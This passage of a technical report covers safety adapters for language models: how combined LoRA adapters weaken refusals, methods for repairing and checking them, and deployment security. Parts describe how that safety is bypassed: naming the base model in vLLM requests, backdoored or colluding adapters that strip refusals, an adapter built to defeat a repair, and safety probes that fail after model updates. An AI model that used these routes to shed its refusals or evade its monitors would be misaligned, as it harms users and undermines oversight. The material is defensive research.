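Multiplying this out gives the terms S₂T₁x and T₂S₁x, which appear only when both adapters are attached. In S₂T₁x, the safety adapter in the second layer acts on a change the task adapter made in the first. Testing each adapter alone can't measure these terms. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) showed that individually harmless adapters can remove refusal when combined.

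Some merging methods average the updates instead of adding them, which halves each update when there are two adapters. In the toy example, averaging gives 4 + 1 − 0.75 = 4.25, and the model answers again.

### How much real adapters interfere

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured how far pairs of adapters depart from simple addition. They trained rank-16 adapters for code, mathematics, safety and other tasks, then combined them in pairs at strengths from 0 to 1.2. From the model's scores for the next word with each adapter alone, they predicted its scores with both:

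predicted = (scores with adapter 1) + (scores with adapter 2) − (base scores)

They converted the scores to probabilities, measured the gap between the prediction and the real combined model, and divided it by the gap between the combined model and the base model. A ratio of zero means the adapters' effects are additive.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ratio averaged 8.5% for code paired with safety and 2.5% for code paired with mathematics. A random update of the same size gave about 0.4%. The difference between the two pairs was about 6 percentage points on code prompts and almost zero on mathematics prompts. The difference also appeared in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in Llama-3.1-8B, and in a small model after full fine-tuning.

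The difference between the pairs depended heavily on the format of the prompt. On 60 public code prompts, it was 6.9 points in plain text, 0.3 points in the template used to train the adapters, and 12.5 points in a chat format not used in their training. A developer who tests only in the training format could miss most of the interaction.

These ratios describe the probabilities of the first word of a reply. An interaction could make refusals stronger or weaker, and Zhu and colleagues didn't measure harmful answers. Their results are a reason to test combinations that include a safety adapter, but they don't show how often those combinations fail.

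*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) combined two or three adapters trained on different subjects and found that the angle between their weight updates was a weak predictor of interference. A merging method that takes these angles into account did no better than ordinary averaging. But the combined Llama models answered only about 0.5% of the test questions correctly, and the Mistral models about 1.2%, so there was little accuracy for interference to reduce.

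*Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that separately trained adapters overlap more at higher ranks. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because two large sets of random directions overlap more than two small ones. Low-rank adapters can still be hard to merge. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) found adapters harder to merge than fully fine-tuned models, and suggested that different tasks compete for the same few directions. By contrast, *LoRA on the Go* (2025) merged up to 20 adapters chosen for each input and found stable performance on ordinary tasks.

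The effects of faulty adapter files can be mistaken for interference. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon found that some public adapters were made for a different version of the base model, and that others had updates close to zero. Including these adapters raised the measured interference by about 10 percentage points. Developers should check the base version and the size of the update before combining adapters, which is quick to do.

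The merging method also matters. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) removes the parts of a safety adapter that overlap with the user's adapter before adding the two. In its tests, some general merging methods led to slightly fewer harmful answers than this one but lost clearly more accuracy on the user's task.

### Repairing a finished task adapter

Someone who downloads a task adapter usually has neither its training data nor a good set of refusals. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) developed Neural Weight Translation for this situation in *You Snooze, You Lose*. A neural network takes the adapter's weights and outputs the weights the adapter might have had if its training had included refusals.

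To train this translator, the researchers made about ten pairs of rank-32 adapters in each of eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. They trained one adapter in each pair only on the field's data, and the other on the same data plus a safety dataset. They kept two adapters from each field for testing.

The translator combines two networks. The cautious one moves an adapter about a quarter of the distance to its safe counterpart and preserves its knowledge well. The aggressive one moves it further than the whole distance, and makes adapters from different fields so alike that they lose much of their expertise. A third network mixes the two outputs for each matrix:

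W_new = (1 − g)W_cautious + gW_aggressive

It sets g between 0 and 1 using simple statistics, such as the average and spread of the weights and the layer's depth.

The base models had no instruction or safety training, so the adapter had to supply all the refusals. These are the shares of answers to harmful prompts that Llama Guard judged unsafe, with the change in accuracy on harmless questions:

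| Base model | Task adapter | After translation | Trained with safety data | Accuracy change after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9% | 7.2% | 0.1% | −8.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 74.3% | 9.3% | 0.3% | −6.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.4% | 22.2% | 19.1% | −0.6 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.0% | 5.8% | 0.2% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 66.4% | 5.1% | 0.1% | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.8% | 17.0% | 0.2% | −0.6 points |
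| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.3% | 19.1% | 1.9% | −8.1 points |

Translation reduced attack success on the unsafe adapter from about 70% to 13%, averaged over three scorers. Reported knowledge retention, which measures how closely the repaired model's answers to harmless questions resemble the original adapter's, was 88%. Including safety data from the start brought attack success down to 1.4%, so that is the better option when the training data is available.

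The repair carried over fairly well to new fields. When Arazzi and colleagues left a field out of the translator's training, Llama Guard's rate for that field rose by 0.7 to 6.7 points. Two kinds of automated jailbreak were more of a problem. By Llama Guard's count, they succeeded 72% and 89% of the time before translation, and 28% and 33% after.

The results were weaker on 14 adapters downloaded from a public site. Coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved and two got worse, by 4 and 6 points. Of 1,000 harmful prompts, 207 changed from a harmful answer to a safe one and 61 changed from safe to harmful. Five of the adapters were made for instruction-tuned models, so testing them on plain base models doesn't show how the repair would work in their intended use.

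The user of a translator needs no data, but its publisher needs both kinds of training data and a new set of pairs for every base model. The main tests left out chat models, which most people would want to repair. The harmless questions tested were ordinary ones from each field, which are easier than harmless requests that look harmful. The method also fails against someone who has the translator and publishes an adapter designed to defeat it. One such adapter answered 85.0% of harmful questions after the repair, compared with 2.5% for the unaltered version.

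### Reusing one safety adapter across tasks

SafeGene, the method of Wang and colleagues, leaves the task adapter as it is and adds a safety adapter that works for several tasks. The researchers build one for each base model:

1. Fine-tune a safe chat model on 320 harmful examples to get a damaged copy.
2. Train a rank-64 adapter on the damaged copy so that it imitates the safe model, using 3,000 safety examples and some harmless ones.
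3. Keep the adapter in the 70% of layers whose activations respond most strongly to harmful prompts relative to harmless ones.
4. Add it to each model that has learned a new task, and adjust one strength per layer using 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples.

The last step rescales the safety update in each layer ℓ to a_ℓΔW_ℓ, where only the number a_ℓ can change. a_ℓ starts at 1, and the training objective penalises moving it far from 1.

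The researchers tested five models on four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging sentiment, comparing sentences and answering yes-or-no questions. These are the average attack success rates over the four tasks and three sets of harmful prompts:

| Model | Before task training | After task training | With SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% |
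| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |

Average task accuracy hardly changed, from 90.06% to 90.12%. The adapter roughly undid the damage from task training in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and made two of the other models safer than they were originally.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the scorer. On a sample of 2,400 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a different judging model labelled 80 (3.3%) as harmful after task training and 11 (0.5%) with SafeGene. The task data may also exaggerate the problem, because all four tasks call for short answers, and training on short answers inflated the harmful-answer rates in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests.

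Most of the benefit comes from the shared adapter itself. With every strength fixed at 1, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers on BeaverTails an average of 36.0% of the time, compared with 49.6% without the adapter. Adjusting the strengths lowered the rate only to 34.6%. A developer without the 128 examples for a new task could therefore skip the adjustment and lose little of the benefit.

The largest gap in the evidence is that Wang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, which can be a serious problem when someone restores safety to a finished model. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Safe LoRA cut attack success on a Llama model from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised refusals of difficult harmless prompts from 11.1% to 43.7%. SafeGene's tests also left out long conversations, other languages, tool use, and tasks with long answers. The adapter only fits models with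 the same architecture and matching layers, so one made for Qwen2.5-7B won't fit Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The two projects disagree about whether one safety update can serve many tasks. Arazzi and colleagues subtracted each unsafe adapter from its safe counterpart and compared the resulting differences across fields. Their cosine similarity averaged only 0.028, and they conclude that no fixed direction can make an arbitrary adapter safe. But one fixed update in SafeGene lowered harmful answers on all four tasks, which counts against so general a conclusion. Separate training runs can reach the same behaviour through different weights, so a low similarity doesn't rule out one update that works for all of them. The models also differed, and SafeGene only had to restore refusals that its chat models had already learned.

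### Combinations to test before release

A developer who ships adapters as separate files should run the acceptance test on these combinations:

- the base model alone, which is what remains if every adapter is missing
- the base model with the safety adapter
- each task adapter without the safety adapter, to find out how bad a missing file would be
- each task adapter with the safety adapter
- every larger combination that users can select
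- the lowest and highest strengths that users can set, with some settings in between
- any merged version, at the numerical precision of the deployed model

The prompts should include plain text and the real product's chat format, because the training template can hide interactions. They should also include harmless requests. *SLIM* (2026), a study of merging, averages the refusal rate on harmful prompts with the share of harmless prompts that the model doesn't refuse. A model that refuses everything therefore scores 50 out of 100, instead of the 100 it would score on harmful prompts alone.

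If the product has a probe (a small classifier that detects harmful prompts from the model's activations), the probe also needs retesting with each combination. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that adding an adapter could make an unchanged probe unreliable, and that adapters trained for safety did more damage than one trained on general instructions. The errors were largest after 25 training steps, so the probe needs retesting even after a slight update.

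The number of combinations grows quickly. If the safety adapter is always on and users can choose from n task adapters, there are n + 1 combinations with at most one task adapter, 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 with at most two, and 2ⁿ with any number:

| Task adapters | At most one at a time | At most two | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

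With four possible strengths for each of ten task adapters, plus off, the total is 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million.

Safety behaviour that holds in small combinations of adapters can fail in larger ones, so testing only the small combinations isn't enough. For example, if a model refuses when its refusal score is above 5, a safety adapter might raise the score to 6 while two task adapters each lower it by 0.6. The model would then refuse with either task adapter alone, at 5.4, but answer with both, at 4.8.

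Each test also needs 2,995 prompts without a failure to show a failure rate below 0.1%, so 56 combinations need 167,720 answers even with one answer per prompt. With that many tests, some unsafe combinations are likely to pass by luck. Keeping the chance of any false pass below 5% takes about 7,000 prompts per combination, or roughly 393,000 in all.

The easiest solution is to let the software load only combinations that have passed testing. If users can load only one task adapter at a time, always with the safety adapter at full strength, an eleventh task adapter adds one combination to test, compared with 1,024 if they can mix task adapters freely.

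## Using an adapter as a separate checker

A safety adapter changes the weights that produce every answer, so it can make ordinary answers worse and interfere with a task adapter loaded beside it. If the adapter instead works as a separate checker, the base model answers as it did before, and the adapter classifies the request or the answer as safe or harmful, or rewrites a harmful answer.

The usual checker is a separate guard model, such as Llama Guard, which has to process the text again from the start. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measured 50 to 90 milliseconds per prompt for guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A probe, which works on activations the base model has already computed, added about 4 milliseconds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google research that informed the company's use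 of such probes in its products.

An ordinary low-rank adapter has the same problem as a guard model. Attaching it changes the activations in nearly every layer, so the software can't reuse the ones already computed for the base model and has to run the whole model a second time.

### Modules that run beside the model

*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid the second run by keeping the safety module outside the base model. The best checker in the paper is a miniature copy of the base model, with vectors one-sixteenth as long, that runs alongside it. This side network receives the base model's activations at every layer but sends nothing back, so the base model's output stays the same.

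They compared checkers by AUC, the chance that a random harmful example gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Checker | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | False claims in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model, 25 million parameters | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Side network | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Second run of the 7B model with a rank-32 adapter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

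The side network did at least as well as the adapter, except on Mistral and Gemma models, where the adapter was slightly better. The side network adds less than 1% to the computation, while the adapter doubles it.

A checker can have a good AUC and still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that a product needs. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the guard model ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were ordinary instructions. When the harmless ones looked harmful, it caught only 15% to 31%, although its AUC was still 0.76 to 0.86.

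Krishna and colleagues also built modules that change the answer. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The safety module computes scores of its own, and the software mixes the two sets:

probabilities = softmax(λ × base scores + (1 − λ) × safety scores)

At λ = 1 the base model alone determines the answer, and at λ = 0 the module's scores do. In an invented example, the answer can open only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model scores these at 3 and 1, and the module scores them at 0 and 4. The chance of "Sorry" is then 12% at λ = 1, 73% at λ = 0.5 and 98% at λ = 0. The operator can change λ for each request without retraining. Mixing scores this way with an ordinary safety adapter would require running the model both with and without the adapter.

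In the targeted version, a checker sets λ to 1 if it classifies the request as safe and to 0 otherwise. When λ is 1, the answer is exactly the base model's. The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B, which has had no explicit safety training, with two kinds of module. One is a side network without a low-rank adapter. The other copies the model's last two layers and trains a low-rank adapter on the copies.

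| Version of Zephyr-7B | Harm score, StrongREJECT | Safe answers, JailbreakBench | Conversation score, MT-Bench | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 15% | 7.07 | 51.2% |
| Ordinary safety adapter | 0.04 | 66% | 6.37 | 46.0% |
| Copied layers, with checker | 0.11 | 55% | 7.07 | 50.2% |
| Side network, with checker | 0.04 | 74% | 6.89 | 48.7% |

The side network appears to match or beat the ordinary adapter on every measure, but some of its measured safety may come from poor writing. Without the checker, its conversation score fell quickly as λ approached 0, and StrongREJECT gives useless answers a low harm score. The copied layers produce better text, so they allow a cleaner comparison. In that comparison, the modular design preserved more ability but was less safe.

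Most of the preserved ability comes from the checker. Without it, the copied layers kept 92% of the base model's conversation score, barely more than the ordinary adapter's 90%. An ordinary adapter might do just as well if a checker switched it on only for harmful requests. *CLEAR* takes roughly this approach. It first processes the prompt with the safety adapter off to choose the adapter's strength, which it then uses throughout the answer.

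Krishna and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that look harmful. These are the requests a checker is most likely to misjudge, so the targeted version's rate of over-refusal is unknown.

### Correcting an answer after the model has written it

A low-rank adapter can also avoid the second run if it applies only to later tokens. A model's attention modules compute vectors called keys and values for every token, and the software caches them to reuse for each new token. An ordinary adapter changes the keys and values of the whole text, so it can't use the base model's cache. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) applies the adapter only to tokens after a short marker. The keys and values before the marker are the same as the base model's, so the adapter can reuse them from the cache.

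If the cache holds T tokens and the adapter must process n new ones before replying, the work grows with T × n, compared with (T + n)² for an ordinary adapter. For 5,000 cached tokens and 10 new ones, that is 50,000 units of work compared with about 25 million. These formulas leave out constant factors and the time taken to write the reply. The measured speed-up for the checking step was at most 35-fold.

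Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, built a correction system from these adapters. Suppose a user's question leads the model to write an answer containing an ethnic stereotype:

1. The unmodified base model writes the answer and leaves its keys and values in the cache.
2. The software adds the marker for the router, an adapter trained to classify answers. The router picks one label: general harm, profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence or no harm.
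3. If the label were "no harm", the user would get the original answer. Here it is "social bias".
4. The software swaps the router's marker for that of the social bias corrector, another adapter, which writes a new version without the stereotype.
5. The new version goes to the user and replaces the original in the conversation.

The router's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of cases it finds, was above 80% on three datasets. A router on a 2-billion-parameter Granite model matched or beat prompted models with up to 12 billion parameters. The reference labels came from another model, Granite Guardian, so the score measures agreement with that model rather than with people. The test answers also came from the harmful side of each dataset, so it is unclear how often the router would flag an ordinary answer.

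To test the correctors, Campbell and colleagues had a judging model compare each correction with the original harmful answer. These are the shares of comparisons that the correction won on the SafeRLHF dataset, with the 2-billion-parameter model and a Llama judge:

| Type of harm | Same model, prompted to correct | Corrector alone | Router and corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 100% | 99% | 99% |
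| Profanity | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Sexual content | 93% | 93% | 76% |
| Social bias | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Unethical behaviour | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| Violence | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Prompting the model to correct the answer worked as well as a trained corrector and better than the full system, possibly because the system's router sometimes picks the wrong corrector. These win rates don't measure how many corrections were still harmful, since a correction can be better than a very harmful answer and still be unacceptable. The router also picks only one label, so correcting a violent answer full of profanity may remove the violence but leave the profanity. Running the router again on the corrected answer could catch the remaining profanity.

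The clearest benefit is speed. In conversations of five turns, the time before an adapter's first token stayed constant, but with ordinary adapters it grew as the conversation got longer. Campbell and colleagues expect the system to be 7 to 20 times faster than one built from ordinary adapters, but they take that figure from Greenewald and colleagues' earlier tests. They didn't compare the system's speed with that of the base model running without any checks.

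### How much capacity a classifier needs

The prompt classifiers in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* were an encoder, which processes the whole prompt at once, and a decoder, which works from left to right like a chat model. Each had 400 million parameters. The adapters had rank 16 and covered every linear layer. Accuracy here is the average of two shares, the share of harmful prompts classified correctly and the share of harmless prompts classified correctly, measured on prompts similar to the training data.

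| Model and output | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Encoder, label, after tuning both learning rates | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Decoder, label from an added classifier | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Decoder, written verdict | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Decoder, written verdict and reason | 82.7% | 82.6% |

Lack of capacity doesn't explain the gaps. The adapter has 8.1 million parameters, enough to store about 16 million bits at 2 bits each, while the 29,095 training labels contain at most one bit each. At the same rank, a better learning rate closed the encoder's gap and a different training target closed the decoder's. Halving the learning rate also raised the adapter's score for written verdicts by 1.7 points, more than half of that gap.

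The content of the reasons mattered more than their length. Training with the same fixed sentence after every verdict did not help. Training with reasons borrowed from other prompts with the same label preserved about 60% of the gain.

Both kinds of training did badly on unfamiliar prompts. The eight trained versions scored between 54.5% and 69.6% on WildJailbreak, where guessing scores 50%, and wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model given instructions but no training for the task scored 77.7% and flagged 2.6%. That model was about twenty times larger, and its earlier training data may have included the test prompts. But full fine-tuning changed fifty times as many parameters as the adapter and still did much worse than the larger model. Moving the threshold wouldn't fix this for the versions that produce a harm score, because they also ranked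 the prompts less accurately.

The encoder adapter's rate of false flags on OR-Bench had a standard deviation of almost 20 points across training seeds, compared with 2 points for its accuracy on familiar prompts. A developer who trains one checker and tests it only on familiar prompts could therefore be very wrong about how many harmless requests it will block.

How well a classifier performs seems to depend more on what the base model already knows about harm than on the adapter's rank. The linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B has one weight for each of the 3,584 numbers in an activation vector, yet it matched a rank-32 adapter at detecting harmful requests. A small checker on a large model is therefore a better starting point than a large update to a small model, though Krishna and colleagues tested the probe only on prompts similar to its training data. Rank may matter more for activated adapters.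 Greenewald and colleagues found that these sometimes need a higher rank than ordinary adapters because they can't change how the model represents the earlier text, but none of the experiments needed more than rank 32.

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | If the module is missing | If a task adapter is added | Extra cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety adapter | The base model answers as normal | It can weaken refusals | None once merged |
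| Separate guard model | No verdict arrives | The guard model is unaffected | A second model's run |
| Side module | No verdict or safety scores arrive | The module's input changes | 1–6% more computation, 5–7% more time |
| Router and correctors | No label arrives | The cache may no longer fit | A short check, and a second answer if needed |

A missing checker is easier to notice than a missing safety adapter, because the software can refuse to release any answer that has no verdict. If only a corrector is missing, the router still identifies the harm, and the software can send a standard refusal. If the checker in the targeted design is missing, the software can set λ to 0 for every request, which preserves safety but lowers the quality of ordinary answers. None of these measures helps if someone replaces the checker file with one that approves everything, which is a file integrity problem.

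Task adapters are a serious problem for anything that reads a model's activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models, then changed the models and kept the probes the same. Adding an adapter lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and merging the adapter into the weights barely changed that figure. Storing the weights with fewer bits caused a drop that large in only 2% of cases. Across all the updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 36% of cases for probes that detect harmful requests and 8% for probes that detect refusal.

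Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was still in the activations but had moved. Duan also repaired the probes without new labels, by matching the two models' activations on the same prompts. This worked in all 111 cases that needed it, although a repair counted as successful if it recovered just half of the lost AUC. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) is more encouraging, since its probes still ranked prompts well on later models derived from the original.

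Even a probe that ranks prompts well can fail at a fixed threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, one model update raised the false alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, though AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in the main tests. With 100,000 harmless requests a day, that would mean about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. Developers can reset the threshold with little effort by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model. In tests, this brought the false alarm rate back to almost exactly the intended level.

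Krishna and colleagues didn't test their side modules with task adapters, but those modules depend on the same activations and probably need the same checks. The router has a related problem because, if an ordinary medical adapter wrote the answer, the cache contains that adapter's keys and values, which the router wasn't trained on. The software can reprocess the text with the base model's weights, but this loses the time saved by reusing the cache.

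The compute used by the router and correctors depends on how often answers need correcting. If 2% of 1,000-token answers need a correction of the same length, the system writes about 20 extra tokens per request on average. But the router needs the complete answer before it can choose a label, so users can't see the text as the model writes it unless the software can withdraw text it has already shown. A checker that reads only the request can finish before the first word appears.

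## Securing a deployment whose safety is a separate file

When a company keeps a model's refusal behaviour in a separate adapter, every safe answer depends on the server loading the right file and applying it to that request, however well the adapter was trained.

### How a server selects an adapter

A server can load the base model's weights W once and share them among many adapters, keeping a pair of small matrices, A and B, for each adapter. When requests for different adapters arrive together, the server computes Wx for all of them and adds each request's (α/r)BAx. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and a rank-16 adapter on all its linear layers takes about 84 megabytes. Twenty adapters therefore add 1.7 gigabytes, while twenty merged models would need 320 gigabytes.

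Each request to vLLM, a widely used open-source server, names a model. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* manual page explains that this can be an adapter or the base model. So even when a safety adapter is loaded, a request that names the base model bypasses it.

vLLM also applies at most one adapter to each prompt, so a customer who selects a medical adapter doesn't get the safety adapter. A developer can get around this by combining the two files in advance. Placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices gives a single adapter whose update is exactly the sum of the two:

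ΔW_safety + ΔW_task = [s₁B₁ s₂B₂] × [A₁ above A₂]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two adapters' multipliers, α/r. A rank-8 safety adapter and a rank-16 task adapter combine into one rank-24 adapter, which needs its own safety test like any other combination.

Some settings can disable an adapter without an error message. vLLM lets an operator assign one default adapter to prompts with images and another to prompts with audio, but it applies neither if a prompt contains both. Another setting limits adapters to certain matrices, so a safety adapter trained only on up projections would do nothing on a server that adapts only the attention output matrices.

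vLLM can also load adapters while it is running, and can replace one with new weights under the same name. This feature is off by default. The project's security guide, vLLM's *Security*, calls it "not a secure operation" and advises operators to limit it to trusted administrators. Some tools need it anyway. The configuration in AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading*, a guide to software that manages vLLM servers, marks the feature as required. Dynamo, the serving system described in NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, can load adapters at run time from local files, cloud storage or Hugging Face. Operators of such systems have to rely more heavily on network restrictions.

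In version 26 of Apple's operating systems, for example, app developers could add their own adapters to the built-in language model. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each adapter was about 160 megabytes and worked with only one version of the system model, so developers had to train a new one for each version. They also needed Apple's permission to deploy an adapter, though not to train or test one. In 2025, developers reported on the Apple Developer Forums that the system compared a signature in the adapter with the installed model and loaded the adapter only if the two matched.

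An app that refuses to load a mismatched task adapter can fall back on the unadapted model with little harm, but with a safety adapter the same fallback would remove the protection.

Apple has since dropped custom adapters. Version 27 doesn't support them, according to a reply in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*. Apple still uses its own adapters for some image-editing features, and its safety measures include separate guardrail models for different languages.

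### Who could remove or replace the safety adapter

| Who | Access needed | Would merging the safety adapter help? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator, by mistake | Normal control of the server's settings | Yes, unless they deploy the unmerged base model |
| A customer choosing a task adapter | Permission to name an adapter in a request | Yes, but the task adapter can still weaken refusals |
| An intruder | The server's control functions or stored files | Only if they can't load adapters or change the model |
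| The publisher of a downloaded adapter | None, because the operator installs the file | Very little |
| The owner of a device | The weights, which are already on the device | Only against simple detaching |

If an operator's new server configuration lists the base model but leaves out the adapter, the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. Ordinary questions still get good answers, and the difference appears only in responses to harmful requests, which most users never make.

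The customer in the second row does nothing wrong by picking the medical adapter. The service offers it, and the server provides it on request. If the developer has merged the safety adapter into the base model, the medical adapter runs on top of the safer weights.

An API key (a password that programs send with each request) is not enough to protect a vLLM server from an intruder who can reach it, because vLLM checks the key only for some functions. It checks the key before loading an adapter, but not before running some functions that generate text or one that can update the model's weights. Merging the adapter into the model removes the adapter file as a target, but someone who can change the weights can still change the merged model.

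The publisher of a harmful adapter doesn't need access to the server. Merging the safety adapter into the base model doesn't stop a downloaded adapter from counteracting it, and merging the downloaded adapter too makes that adapter harder to inspect or remove.

The owner of a device can copy the weights and run them in software that ignores every check. If the base model is public, they can download it without the safety adapter. If it is private, merging the adapter into the base weights prevents them from detaching it, but they can still fine-tune the refusals away, as Lermen and colleagues did.

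### Harmful shared adapters

Arazzi and colleagues report that public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and Li and colleagues point out in their survey of fine-tuning security that no established process exists for reviewing them. Some adapters are unsafe because their publishers trained them without any refusals. An ordinary safety test will usually expose these. Backdoored adapters are harder to catch, because the test prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

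Li and colleagues combined a backdoored adapter with an ordinary task adapter. Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 98–99% of 99 harmful test prompts before the combination and 9–10% afterwards. Its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell by only about one point, from 73.4% to 72.4–72.5%, so a user who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect anything. The researchers also tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but it refused at most 2% of the prompts to begin with, so its refusal rate had little room to fall.

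Discarding a suspicious adapter is safer than trying to repair it, because repair is unreliable. Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate by at most four points in each of Li and colleagues' four tests on these combined adapters. Li and colleagues also tried Antidote, which deletes weights associated with harmful answers, on a different backdoor in the plain Llama-3.2-3B model. Attack success rose from 64% to 98% with the trigger and from 4% to 88% without it. Their scoring counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so some of the increase may be garbled text, but the model was no longer usable either way.

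The survey also describes automated detectors such as PEFTGuard, which examines an adapter's weights. Its developers reported near-perfect accuracy on a collection of 13,300 adapters, but it needs retraining for each model architecture and detected none of the adapters made with one later attack.

BEAT needs only the model's text output. Its developers reported an average AUC of 99.6% on backdoors that disable refusal. When Li and colleagues tested it on backdoors that change how a model classifies text, it caught at most 2% of the prompts containing triggers, with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms. BEAT looks for changes in refusal, so it would be expected to miss these backdoors. An operator who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't be sure of choosing a detector that will catch it.

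### Whether a weight scan works at other ranks

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on rank. The study used adapters to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to recognise prompts that try to hijack an application. When such a prompt contained the trigger, the backdoored adapters labelled it harmless between about 31% and 94% of the time on average, depending on their training data. Their accuracy on normal prompts stayed around 95%, about the same as clean adapters.

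Lelle compared two ways of finding the backdoored adapters. One, a behavioural test, adds various phrases to the prompts and checks whether any of them changes the labels unusually often. When some of the phrases resembled the trigger, the test perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from 4 clean ones. When none did, it caught 83–87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms.

The weight scan doesn't run the model at all. For each of the 196 matrices the adapter changes, it calculates the average size of the update,

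size = ‖BA‖/√(dk)

where ‖BA‖ is the update's overall size, and d and k are the matrix's dimensions. It then takes the standard deviation of the 196 sizes. This was between 1.024 and 1.052 for the clean adapters and between 1.062 and 1.119 for the backdoored ones, in units of 0.0001. A threshold of 1.052 therefore separated them perfectly, and the calculation took less than a second on an ordinary processor.

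The same threshold failed at other ranks:

| Adapters | AUC of the scan | With the rank-16 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank 16 | 1.00 | Caught every backdoored adapter |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank 8 | 1.00 | Caught none |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank 32 | 1.00 | Flagged every clean adapter |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rank 16 | 0.65 | Not usable |

The measure evidently grows with rank, so each rank needs its own threshold. Setting one is practical for someone who has clean adapters of the same rank to compare with, because the adapter's configuration file lists the rank. Changing the base model is a bigger problem. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the similar measures that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. On Llama-3.2-1B, the original measure scored 0.56, although the average size of the updates separated six adapters perfectly.

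Even the result at rank 16 is less certain than it looks. The lowest backdoored value was only 1% above the highest clean one, and all the adapters were trained on the same task with the same settings. Adapters from a public site differ in data, learning rate and training time, any of which could change the measure by more than 1%. The test also included only four clean adapters. Even if Lelle had fixed the threshold in advance, seeing no false alarms on those four would have left a 95% upper bound of 53% on the false alarm rate.

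The behavioural test carried over better. With the threshold set on the smaller Qwen model, it flagged all six backdoored adapters tested on the larger one and passed the one clean adapter. But a backdoor with a different kind of trigger completely defeated one of its two measures. Operators can use both methods to reject suspicious files, but a file that passes may still contain a backdoor. The tested adapters were classifiers, so detection rates may differ for adapters that affect refusal in a chat model.

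### Safeguards, starting with the strongest

Merging the safety adapter into the base model is the best first step, because it leaves no separate file to forget or deselect. Task adapters can stay separate and run on top of the merged model, so the server still needs only one large copy of the weights. The operator should also delete the unmerged base model from the server. Merging doesn't stop a task adapter from weakening refusals or someone from deploying a different model.

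If the safety adapter has to stay separate, the operator should bind it to its base model with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The operator records the hashes of the base model, the adapter and its configuration file, and the server checks the files against them before loading. The configuration file is included because it contains the scaling factor α, and changing α from 16 to 4 would cut the adapter to a quarter of its strength without changing its weights.

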